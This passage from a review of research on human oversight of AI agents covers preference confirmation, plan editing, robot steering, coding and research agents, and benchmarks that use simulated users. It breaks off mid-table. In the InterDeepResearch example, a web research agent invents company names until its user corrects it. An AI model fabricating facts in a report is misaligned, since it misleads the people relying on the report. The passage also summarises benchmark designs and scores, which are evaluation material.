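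The success rates were almost the same, 53% with Pista and 50% without, a difference of less than a fifth of one requirement. Participants found slightly more problems with Pista (2.12 per session against 1.75) and wrote fewer, shorter prompts (13 words against 28). Their explanations were also richer, with 4.38 scored points on average against 2.94. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result with Pista.

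The choice of tasks may partly explain the small difference in success. A financial analyst had checked that both tasks were unambiguous, which made the scoring fair but left few preferences for Pista to infer. The experiment therefore mostly tested diagnosis, in the sense used earlier. Only nine of the 16 participants used the list of inferred decisions, whereas 15 used branches, but several said the list helped them notice discrepancies they would have missed.

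*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related Microsoft experiment with more open-ended spreadsheet tasks. It compared an Excel agent with and without a plan mode that asks clarifying questions first. If a user skips a question, the agent makes any assumption it needs and shows it in the plan, where the user can change it. The 24 participants preferred the plan mode and did less refining afterwards when they used it, but the finished workbooks were not notably different.

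The comparison conditions may partly explain why Morae's users got better results when the spreadsheet users did not. People using the simpler spreadsheet agents could look at the sheet and ask for changes, so they could still express a preference, only later and with more typing. TaxyAI's users mostly did not know that another flavour existed. A confirmation should improve the result most when the user would otherwise never find out about the choice.

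### Preferences that users have not formed yet

A more basic objection to asking people to confirm a preference is that they may not have one. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say how deep the treads should be if they have never thought about treads. They may still answer if an agent asks, but the answer won't mean much.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that agents should help people construct such preferences. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. Buyers already have a view on a *search* feature, such as price, so the agent only needs to ask. With an *experience* feature, buyers know what they like once they see it, so they need examples. With a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, buyers need an explanation before they can form a preference. The same feature can fall into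 different categories for different people.

In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, including price, neckline and material, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Nobody went on to choose a sweater, so it is unclear whether these preferences would have lasted or led to a better purchase.

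The researchers then built a test called CoShop, in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users. Each user has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features that make it suitable. Questions reveal preferences only about search features, while examples and explanations reveal preferences about the other two kinds. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the user picks one based on the preferences revealed. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target.

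Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences at the start. When it had to draw them out in conversation, the team succeeded 27.6% of the time. No model did better than 56% in any of the three product areas. Users sometimes failed to recognise the target even when it was among the five recommendations. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target 65% of the time, but users picked it only 56% of the time.

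These scores depend heavily on how the simulated users work. If questions could reveal every preference, GPT-5.2's average success rate would be 57.0% instead of 27.7%. But the rule that questions can't reveal some preferences is an assumption of the test. Saracay and colleagues assigned preferences to categories based on purchasing patterns, and some of the results are odd. Every simulated clothes shopper needs to see examples before forming a view on whether a garment should be waterproof, and every simulated reader needs an explanation before preferring a particular author. Real shoppers can answer both questions without help, so the test probably exaggerates how little an agent can learn by asking. The simulated users also have a fixed target from the start, so their preferences are hidden rather than unformed.

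In the conversations, the agents typically gave no technical explanations, and they often described example products only by features the user had already mentioned. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the user to confirm something they had already said clearly, such as whether a "strong" female lead was a strict requirement. When the researchers replaced one model's product descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The change gave users more to react to without making the agent better at searching.

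### Preferences that surface or change during the task

Some preferences come up only because of what the agent finds. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four kinds of preference in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, again with a language model as the user. The table gives the average score on each kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means that the result satisfied the preference.

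| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | The flight must be direct | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible and unstated | A king-size room would be nice | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | An upgrade for under $150, when the cheapest is $200 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by new information | The user wants a washing machine once the agent mentions one | 0.23 | 0.65 |

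The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the agent earns some credit even when it misses them. The shopping score for triggered preferences is imprecise because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 such preferences.

No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of scenarios. The best rate in the travel scenarios was 21%, which is less bad than it sounds because each scenario has about 11 preferences. An agent with a 90% chance of satisfying each preference would satisfy all of them only about 31% of the time if its misses were independent.

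The researchers also told the agents to consider, before every action, whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences. This didn't help much. In the travel scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent the user an average of 7.5 messages instead of 4.5, but its rate of perfect results fell from 21% to 19%. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions that it finished only 23% of its travel tasks, down from 96%.

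This fits how triggered preferences work in the test. The simulated user mentions such a preference only if the agent brings up that specific feature, and deflects general questions such as "Anything else?" An agent uncertain about the user's known wishes therefore won't discover a triggered preference by asking about those wishes. It has to describe the options in enough detail for the user to notice the relevant feature.

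Preferences that can't be met cause a different problem. A user who wants an upgrade for under $150 will confirm that preference when it appears on a list, but the confirmation is of little use until the agent has checked the fares and can offer the $200 upgrade instead. This is a weakness of any list that the user approves before the work begins, and a reason for an agent to search before asking, as Morae does.

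The models in both tests are several generations old by now, so newer agents may well score higher.

### Concrete choices and written summaries

An agent can ask the user to confirm a general statement ("You prefer comfort to saving money") or to choose between two flights. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote down their preferences for an AI agent. One agent received a person's choices and another received their written preferences. Both then predicted which lottery the person would choose in each of 13 new pairs.

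The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the one with the description 71%. Two choices were enough to match the description. The problem seems to be how people write the descriptions, because descriptions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. When people had to hand over their decisions to one of the two agents, they picked the better one no more often than chance.

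The average difference is small, and descriptions worked better for about a quarter of participants. Lotteries are also simpler than trips, since they differ only in amounts and probabilities. But *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants often mentioned concerns about quality and personalisation when using AI for their emails, yet these concerns did not predict which emails they wanted help with. If an agent asked them to confirm a summary of those concerns, they would probably agree, and the agent would still offer help with the wrong emails.

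A summary applies to more decisions than a single choice does, though. Picking the noon flight reveals little about which hotel the user wants, because the user may have chosen it for the departure time, the lack of a connection or the airline. The agent could ask for the concrete choice first and then show what it inferred: "I'll also look for a hotel near the venue, even if it costs more." The user can then correct the inference before it affects the hotel search.

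### How much a "yes" is worth

Asking users to confirm a guess takes up their time and teaches the agent little if they would probably have accepted a wrong guess too. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the user wants the direct flight, and that users always accept a correct guess. If they also accept 20% of wrong guesses, a "yes" raises the probability that the guess is right to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or 92%. If they accept 90% of wrong guesses, it rises only to 72%.

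No published experiment appears to have measured this acceptance rate for preferences an agent has inferred. The nearest evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), in which 50 participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

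Users of an agent should do better than Wu's participants, who had no stake in the texts and were told that the choice was their own, whereas an agent presents a guess. The participants also saw only one response at that point. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened. Preferences about one's own holiday are probably closer to those attitudes than to opinions about an unfamiliar text. But even with a 50% detection rate, users would confirm many wrong guesses.

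The wording of an inference may also affect whether users accept it. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investment behaviour. Those who received positive predictions rated them as more valid and more personal than those who received negative ones did. A user might accept "you value quality" more readily than "you dislike spending money", even if both would lead the agent to choose the same hotel.

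There is also some evidence that people do object to an agent's assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used an interface that listed the agent's assumptions about a task. Three participants disagreed with the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. Several wanted to edit the list and have the agent act on the changes. But people can trust a plausible plan that is wrong, and one of Pista's users reported checking less thoroughly because the tool seemed more trustworthy.

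A side-by-side display should reduce the risk because it removes one of the conditions that made Wu's swaps hard to notice. When two flights are shown and neither is preselected, the user has to compare them, or at least pick one. Reading several options takes longer, however, and a long list may lead people to pick the first item. For a low-stakes choice, a visible default that the user can change, as in Kumar and colleagues' plan mode, may be enough.

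Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could have people choose between real options, wait a while, and then have an agent present either the right inference or a deliberately wrong one, sometimes alone and sometimes next to an alternative. The share of wrong inferences that people accept would show how reliable their confirmations are in each format. Until someone measures this, developers who see users confirm 95% of an agent's guesses can't tell whether the agent guesses well or the users confirm without checking.

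## Experiments in which people edit an agent's plan and its steps

A user who edits an agent's plan can make the result worse, because some of what they change may have been right, while confirming a wrong guess does not make the result any worse. He, Demartini and Gadiraju show both effects in *Plan-Then-Execute*, an experiment in which they gave 248 people the same six tasks and varied whether each person could edit the agent's plan, its individual steps, both or neither.

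### Four groups and six tasks

The agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out, turning each main step into one action, such as booking a flight. Participants allowed to edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started. Those allowed to intervene in the steps could approve, redirect or replace each action before it happened, and have the agent retry a step if they disliked the result. Nobody could change the plan once the agent had started carrying it out.

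Each group had 60 to 64 people, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They worked in a simulation and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. The researchers supplied the requests, so participants had little private information to add, and the experiment mostly tests whether people can diagnose an agent's mistakes.

The table gives the percentage of correct results for each task, depending on what participants could edit.

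| Task | What was wrong | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | The plan put both trades in one step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay off a credit card | The plan had no step for finding the full card number | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | The plan had a needless last step, which could lead to a second booking | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | Nothing | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
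| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | Nothing | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was right, but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| **Average** | | **54** | **53** | **47** | **56** |

On average, the group that could edit both the plan and its steps did slightly better than the fully automatic agent, and the group that could edit only the plan did worse. Neither kind of editing had a consistent advantage across the tasks.

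### Where editing helped and where it hurt

The currency request was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. Since the agent performed only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never made the second trade. Participants who could edit only the steps couldn't fix this, because the plan had no step left for the missing trade. Those who could edit the plan had to split the step in two, and few of them got a correct result.

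This success rate was low partly because the agent could take only one action per step. The tutorial explained this rule, but some participants may have noticed both trades in the plan and forgotten that the agent could make only one of them. Many agents can carry out several actions for one step, so their users would not need to make this repair.

In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered success from 95% to 75%. Bad edits caused almost all of the drop. When the researchers excluded runs in which editing had lowered the plan's quality, the plan-only group succeeded 94% of the time. That figure isn't a fair estimate of the benefit of editing, because it leaves out the cases in which editing did harm. The request may have misled people because it moved Thursday's alarm to 8 in the evening, and a participant who "corrected" this to the morning would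 have spoiled a working plan.

In the Japan trip task, the error came after planning. The plan told the agent to choose an itinerary, and the agent usually chose one that did not match the request. Editing the plan beforehand did not help because the plan contained no mistake. Participants who could edit the steps had a chance to override the agent's choice, which raised success from 6% to 23%, but most of them still ended up with a wrong result.

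Where users can step in matters, because access to the steps didn't help with the currency trades and access to the plan didn't help with the Japan trip. The researchers suggest letting users move back and forth between the plan and the steps. One participant similarly proposed making a plan, testing it, looking at the result and revising the plan.

### Why the average barely changes

These cases correspond to the recoveries and disruptions described earlier. The experiment did not compare the same person's results with and without editing, so it can't give the exact rates of either. But if the groups were otherwise similar, their success rates limit what those rates could be.

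Every automatic run of the currency task failed, so every success after a plan edit was a recovery, and the recovery rate was 10% to 13%. For the Japan trip, users with access to the steps rescued between 18% and 24% of the failing runs. The rate is 18% if users made none of the few successful runs fail, and 24% if they made all of them fail.

For the alarms, plan editing must have spoiled between 21% and 26% of the runs that would have succeeded. Only 5 in 100 automatic runs failed, so users had few failures to fix. Even if they had fixed all five, the overall effect would have been negative once they spoiled more than about one in 19 of the successful runs.

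These effects partly cancel out in the average. Suppose 100 people do all six tasks. According to the table, letting them edit both the plan and the steps produces 37 more successes on the currency, repair and Japan tasks, and 24 fewer on the other three. The net gain is 13 successes in 600 attempts, or about 2 percentage points. If people can edit only the plan, they gain 10 successes on the currency task and lose 49 on the others.

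The average also depends on the mix of tasks. The researchers chose three flawed plans and three correct ones. Editing would have looked better with more tasks like the currency trades and worse with more like the alarms. The comparison between 54% and 56% is therefore a poor guide to how editing would affect a different set of tasks.

Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since 3 percentage points on one task amount to about two people. Only three effects were statistically significant: plan editing helped with the currency trades and hurt with the alarms, and step editing helped with the Japan trip after the researchers excluded plans that users had made worse. The scoring used for these figures allows harmless extra actions, such as another flight search. When the agent's actions must match a reference sequence exactly, the fully automatic group comes first, with 53% against 48%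 for the group that edited both the plan and the steps.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its success rates are out of date. Even when the researchers gave its plan the highest score, the agent succeeded only 67% of the time. It often filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. A current agent should make far fewer of these mistakes, so users would have less to fix.

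### Plan quality, trust and effort

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans from 3.8 out of 5 to 3.6 in the plan-only group and 3.7 in the group that could edit both the plan and the steps. The three good plans got worse on average, and only the currency plan improved. The researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the actual drop may be slightly larger.

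Participants used the delete button more than any other editing button, 394 times compared with 183 additions and 126 splits. Deleting a step also removed the details listed under it, which the agent needed to fill in its actions. Some participants thought the plans were too detailed, so they may have deleted information that only looked redundant. Others asked for an undo button.

Letting people edit the plan did not make them better at judging it. The researchers counted a participant's trust as *calibrated* if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in all four groups. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted every one would also score 50%. Between 80% and 89% of participants who could not edit the currency plan trusted it, although it never produced a correct result. One person who could edit the plans wrote, "I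 mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

People who had edited the steps were no better calibrated in their trust of the finished result. Calibration was between 64% and 66% in every group. For the Japan trip, most participants misjudged the result, and the fully automatic group judged it correctly only 37% of the time.

Participants who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who could edit the steps reported more effort. People who did both took longer than expected, so the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of 30. Being involved in either stage made participants less confident in it. This could be a good sign, because the fully automatic group was the most confident even though 46% of its results were wrong.

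### Better editing tools

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better editor would help, using AMBIPOM, a prototype that shows a plan as a diagram of connected steps. In a basic version, users could edit each step and connection by hand or describe a change to the whole plan in words. The full version also let them request a change to a selected part of the plan, or have a language model merge and split steps.

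Thirteen people from an industry research lab each worked on eight questions, four with each version. For each question they received a plan that could contain errors, and had to revise it and produce the right answer. They succeeded 71.2% of the time with the basic tools and 63.5% with the full set. The difference is only four answers out of 52, too few to show that the extra tools did harm, but the researchers had expected an improvement and saw no sign of it. The tools for merging and splitting still reduced mental effort, and participants liked them.

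A separate test suggests one reason. He, Kim and colleagues took working plans, broke them in known ways and gave a language model instructions describing the repair. On mathematical problems, the repaired plan led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it rewrote just the selected part. When the repair required a new step, the success rates were 86% and 13%. For the partial rewrites, the model wasn't given the rest of the plan and had to leave the connections between the selected part and the rest unchanged. Giving it the whole plan as background raised its success rate with new steps from 13% to 38%.

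Users can therefore identify a problem correctly and still get a bad result because the agent misapplies the correction. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* stresses that people have to find an error and define it before they can steer the agent. A low recovery rate could come from a failure at any of these points, and a better editor helps with only some of them.

Fatigue may also have contributed. The AMBIPOM sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later accepted answers that merely looked plausible. Their trust in the automatic merging and splitting also grew. A short experiment may therefore overestimate how carefully someone would supervise an agent through a working day.

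### Visible and hidden errors

The flawed plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* looked fine, so it is hard to tell whether people would do better with more obvious errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied how obvious the errors were. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed a set of automatic checks, or code that visibly failed those checks.

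Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and they remained highly confident. Many checked the code, but they either ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem or found evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it. Requiring users to review an agent's work may not help much if they don't know what to test.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person recalled becoming more careful after an agent cited an article that did not exist. Another looked closely at an agent's work only when something had broken. A failed automatic test gives users this kind of warning, so it partly explains why they catch visible failures, though they still have to work out the cause.

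### Steering a robot

Visible errors also help explain a much larger gain in a robot experiment. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, let people nudge a robot arm as it moved. A model controlled the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. It represents each short movement as a sequence of tokens. The early tokens set the general direction, and the later ones add detail.

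When a user presses one of six direction keys, the system replaces the first few tokens with ones for that direction, and the model completes the rest of the sequence. The user decides roughly where the arm should go, and the model handles the precise movement. This kind of correction is more specific than a hint but leaves the agent more to do than a takeover.

Chan and Kao first tested how many tokens to replace. They asked the robot to pick up one of four blocks without saying which, then steered it towards a particular one. It picked the intended block 38% of the time with one token replaced, every time with two or four, and 94% of the time with six. With six, the arm also often overshot. Its path became less direct as more tokens were replaced, so too much control interfered with what the model did well.

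Seven people then used the system for two household tasks, where each key press replaced four tokens. One task was to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Without help, the robot succeeded in 10% of attempts. With steering, it succeeded in 72.5%, and the median time for a successful attempt fell from 74 to 42 seconds. By the same reasoning as before, users rescued between 69% and 81% of the runs that would have failed, compared with at most 24% for the Japan trip.

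There are several likely reasons for the difference:

- The robot was very unreliable without help. At a 10% success rate, there were many failures to rescue and few successes to spoil.
- Its errors were easy to see. Anyone can tell that an arm is jamming a drawer by pushing it at an angle, but a plan with a missing currency trade looks complete.
- Users had immediate control. They saw the effect of a key press at once and could reverse a bad one, whereas a participant who spoiled a plan could not go back and repair it.

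In the other task, users helped the robot swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate to hold one sponge temporarily. The model had no memory of earlier observations or actions, so it could not track which sponge had started where. With users' help, the average score rose from 16.7% to 93.8%, including partial credit for each sponge moved correctly. The robot never completed the swap without help. Users supplied the missing memory, which a different model might have had.

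The experiment shows that a person and the model together do better than the model alone. It doesn't show how well people would have done with the same six keys and no model, so the model's own contribution is unclear. The gain also might not carry over to software agents, even with equally responsive controls. Someone watching an agent fill in a booking form could take over immediately, but a wrong return date is harder to notice than a jammed drawer.

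### Human guidance on long coding tasks

Coding agents are an intermediate case because their errors can be hard to see, but tests can reveal many of them. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human guidance with repeated attempts in which the agent received the results of failed tests. It used 20 software tasks that would take an expert an average of more than 16 hours each. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

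| Help given | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Test results and further attempts | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| A human plan at the start | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Human guidance during the run | 45.0 | 58.3 |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0 | 61.7 |

During a run, the agent could ask a person for guidance up to three times, whenever it chose. The person explained what to do next but refused requests for code. With a plan and this guidance, Codex's success rate more than tripled and Claude Code's nearly quadrupled.

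However, test results alone produced most of the improvement. The best human help added another 10 percentage points for Codex (two of the 20 tasks) and 6.7 for Claude Code (just over one task). Comparing the assisted agent with the unaided one would therefore exaggerate how much the person added beyond what an automatic check could provide.

Human plans did save the agents time. Codex took 10.7 minutes per task with a plan, compared with 26.7 when it used test results to correct itself. Claude Code took 15.4 minutes compared with 43.8. These times exclude the time spent writing the plan. On the other hand, the tests were written for the benchmark, and an ordinary user may not have such good ones.

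These figures are also a poor guide to what ordinary users could achieve, because the researchers had written a solution to every task before the experiment, and whoever gave the guidance may have known the solutions. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had to find the mistakes on their own.

### Satisfaction without a measured result

*InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for steering an agent that searches the web and writes a report. Users can follow the search in a diagram, trace a claim back to its source, and stop the agent to give it new instructions. In one example, a headhunter looks for the Chinese founders of companies in a start-up programme. She tells the agent to find a complete list of companies before searching for individual founders. Later she notices that it has invented company names and tells it to stick to the list.

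The example shows how steering could improve a report, but the user study did not measure whether it does. Fifteen frequent users of similar tools tried the system and rated it on a five-point scale, giving it 4.80 for making the research process clear, 4.40 for flexible steering and 4.47 for their satisfaction with the result. The study had no comparison group, and nobody scored the results for accuracy or completeness. Pan and colleagues also tested the system without user intervention on two standard sets of research questions, where it performed competitively.

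The ratings show that participants could follow what the agent was doing and found it easy to redirect. But satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring the results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, more than 80% of the comments were positive, even though involving users did not reliably improve the outcome. Someone using a research agent may also be satisfied with a report because they don't know what it has left out.

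Some of the tasks in Pan and colleagues' study could have been scored objectively. One asked for as many Steam games as possible that use AI as a core part of play. Researchers could count how many of the listed games fit the description and how many suitable ones are missing, then compare the reports that users steered with reports the same agent produced without interruption.

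## Simulated users: how much answers to an agent's questions improve the result

*Plan-Then-Execute* needed 248 people to test a single agent, and repeating that for every new model would be slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore let a language model play the user, as in CoShop and *ACCORD*. Such a *simulated user* can do the same tasks with dozens of agents and offer each the same information. But its answers may be better, or easier to get, than a real person's.

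### What a simulated user knows and when it answers

Researchers usually start from a task with a known correct result, remove some details from the instruction and give them to the simulated user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test for agents that use software tools, follows this design. The model playing the user receives a list of what the user knows, the instruction and the conversation so far. It answers questions about anything on the list and deflects others, for example with "Please decide it yourself". Because the researchers know which details they removed, a program can check whether the agent asked about all of them.

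For the Lisbon trip, the list might contain "direct flights only" and "no more than €150 a night for the hotel". The simulated user would answer a question about connections and deflect one about which airline to choose.

Simulated users also need rules against making things up. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, tells the simulated user to treat the agent's messages as questions or instructions, never as a source of facts. Without this rule, the simulated user might confirm a wrong date just because the agent mentioned it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that the share of valid simulations generally falls as tasks contain more separate pieces of information, since the simulated user can leave out or contradict any of them.

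Some simulated users comment on the agent's plan, some speak only when the agent asks, and some correct the agent after it has acted. Most never lose patience. *EgoBench* (2026) includes a harder mode in which the simulated user may become impatient, bring up irrelevant details, or end the conversation if the agent's replies are too long.

### A more capable user and a better-informed one

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype in which the user and the agent first agree on a plan, can also ask the user for help. If the request is unclear, it asks a question before writing the plan. As the plan is carried out, a lead agent assigns each piece of work to a member of a team that includes a web browser agent, a programming agent and the user. The lead agent is instructed to ask the user for help only after the other members have done their best.

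Mozannar and colleagues tested this arrangement on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions have short, checkable answers but may require web searches, calculations or reading files. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a more capable model, but had no extra information about the questions. The other ran on GPT-4o, like the agent, but had a human-written plan for solving each question. Both commented on the agent's plan, helped when it asked, and gave a final answer if the agent had none.

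| Simulated user | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help | Requests per question when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| More capable | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Better informed | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The better-informed user raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 84. The agent asked for help on only about 16 questions, so those requests can't explain most of the 35 extra correct answers. The rest must have come from comments on the plan or from final answers that the simulated user supplied instead of the agent. It did this for 18% of the questions, or about 29, and the solution plans often contained the correct answer. If most of those 29 answers were right, they could account for most of the gain. The simulated user also revealed the answer in up to 6% of the cases where the agent gave its own final answer.

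Switching the agent to o4-mini would probably have improved the score about as much as adding the more capable simulated user did. Magentic-UI scored 42.5% with o4-mini and no user, though on a different set of GAIA questions.

The contrast suggests that specific knowledge of the task helps more than greater general capability. But the better-informed user knew how to solve a clear question, not what somebody wanted, so the experiment reveals little about the value of private information such as a budget or a dislike of early flights. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound because real users can step in at any time, not just when the agent asks. However, real users rarely have a worked solution in front of them.

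### Five chances to ask about a research report

Private preferences matter more in *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that search the web and write long reports. It contains 100 research requests, half in English and half in Chinese, each paired with a finished report that represents what one particular user wanted. A language model shortened the requests by 10% to 90%, which removed many details about what the report should cover. The simulated user, GPT-5.1, can see the finished report and answers the agent's questions in general terms, without quoting it.

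The agent can consult the user once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing. Each time, it decides whether asking is worth the interruption and, if so, asks one or two questions. Every model also did the same tasks without asking any questions. The score, out of 100, averages five measures of how closely the agent's report matches the finished one, including overall similarity, matching sentences and coverage of the points in the original request.

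| Model | Score without questions | Gain with questions | Average consultations, out of 5 | Reports that improved | Reports that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 63 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 77 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 72 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 74 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 77 | 16 |
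| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 65 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 93 | 6 |

The average gain was 6.39 points. Weaker models generally gained more, partly because they had more room to improve. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro each closed about 24% of the gap to a perfect score, although Llama's gain stands out in points. GPT-5.1 closed 14%. Models that asked more often did not always gain more. Grok gained 8 points from about one consultation per report, while Qwen gained less from three.

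Across all seven models, 74.4% of the reports improved, 19.9% got worse and the rest changed by no more than half a point. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, but the average gain is unlikely to be, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.09 to 7.82 points. The declines are harder to interpret, since an agent may ask about something unimportant or make poor use of a good answer.

A higher score also means only that the report is closer to the one the simulated user had in mind, not that its facts are right. And because the simulated user can see the report used for scoring, its answers might give away too much. Feng, Huang and colleagues found that only 2.1% of its replies contained specific content from the report, as judged by another language model. Results were also similar when the simulated user saw only a summary with 10–20% of the material. So the agents weren't simply copying,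 though few people who ask for a report know in such detail what it should contain.

The researchers also had two people answer Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten of the tasks. The model's average score was 71.3 without questions, 76.8 with human answers and 78.4 with simulated ones, so the gain from human answers was about three-quarters of the gain from simulated answers. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison is valuable because it measures the benefit of asking, not just how realistic the simulated user sounds.

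### Answers that come too late

In a separate test on 30 tasks, Feng, Huang and colleagues let the agent ask questions at only one stage. Questions during planning helped most, even though the agent could ask only once then, compared with three times during the research.

| When the agent could ask | Gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 2.1 | 8.8 |
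| Research only | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Writing only | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| All three stages | 4.7 | 9.7 |

Llama got nearly all of the benefit from one early consultation. Gemini's gain from all three stages was slightly larger than the sum of its gains from each stage alone, so its later questions seem to have brought out new information.

These agents chose their own questions, so it is hard to separate the effect of an answer's timing from the effect of its content. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the content fixed in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks, prevented the agent from asking questions, and inserted the information as a user message at a chosen point in the run. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three runs, for one group of tasks in which agents used online tools and needed 6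 to 20 actions.

| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| An input, such as which data to use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |

Agents that learned the goal within the first tenth of the run did almost as well as those that knew it from the start. Learning it at 30% gave only about a quarter of the benefit. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs remains useful until about halfway through the run, but it added only 3 percentage points at 30% and 50%. Agents that received it at 90% did worse than those that never received it, perhaps because it came too late to redo the work and disturbed what they had already done. These figures come from small samples, so the difference could also be due to chance.

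Information that arrives late can still help. In a group of coding tasks that left out a rule or limit, agents succeeded 56% of the time without the missing information, 81% when they received it 10% of the way through the run, and 68% when they received it 90% of the way through. An agent planning a trip may only have to replace one hotel if it learns the price limit late, but it has to start again if it learns the destination late.

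When agents choose when to ask questions, they rarely ask early. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run and Claude at the halfway point, by which time information about the goal had long since lost most of its value.

### Noticing that something is missing

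An agent can ask a useful question only if it notices that it needs to. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice, using 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that require a database query in SQL. Each task has three to five gaps that prevent a correct solution. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, a request may ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick", or for statistics on northern California schools while naming schools in the south.

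The agent has a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare the agent's question with the list of gaps. The tool returns the missing detail if the question targets one of the gaps, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, and agents without the tool had to fail at least 95% of the time.

Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. This makes timing difficult, since an early answer helps most but the agent may not yet know what to ask.

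The table compares agents that received all the details at the start with agents that had to ask for them. Success means a correct solution in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | SQL: all details given | SQL: had to ask | Software: all details given | Software: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
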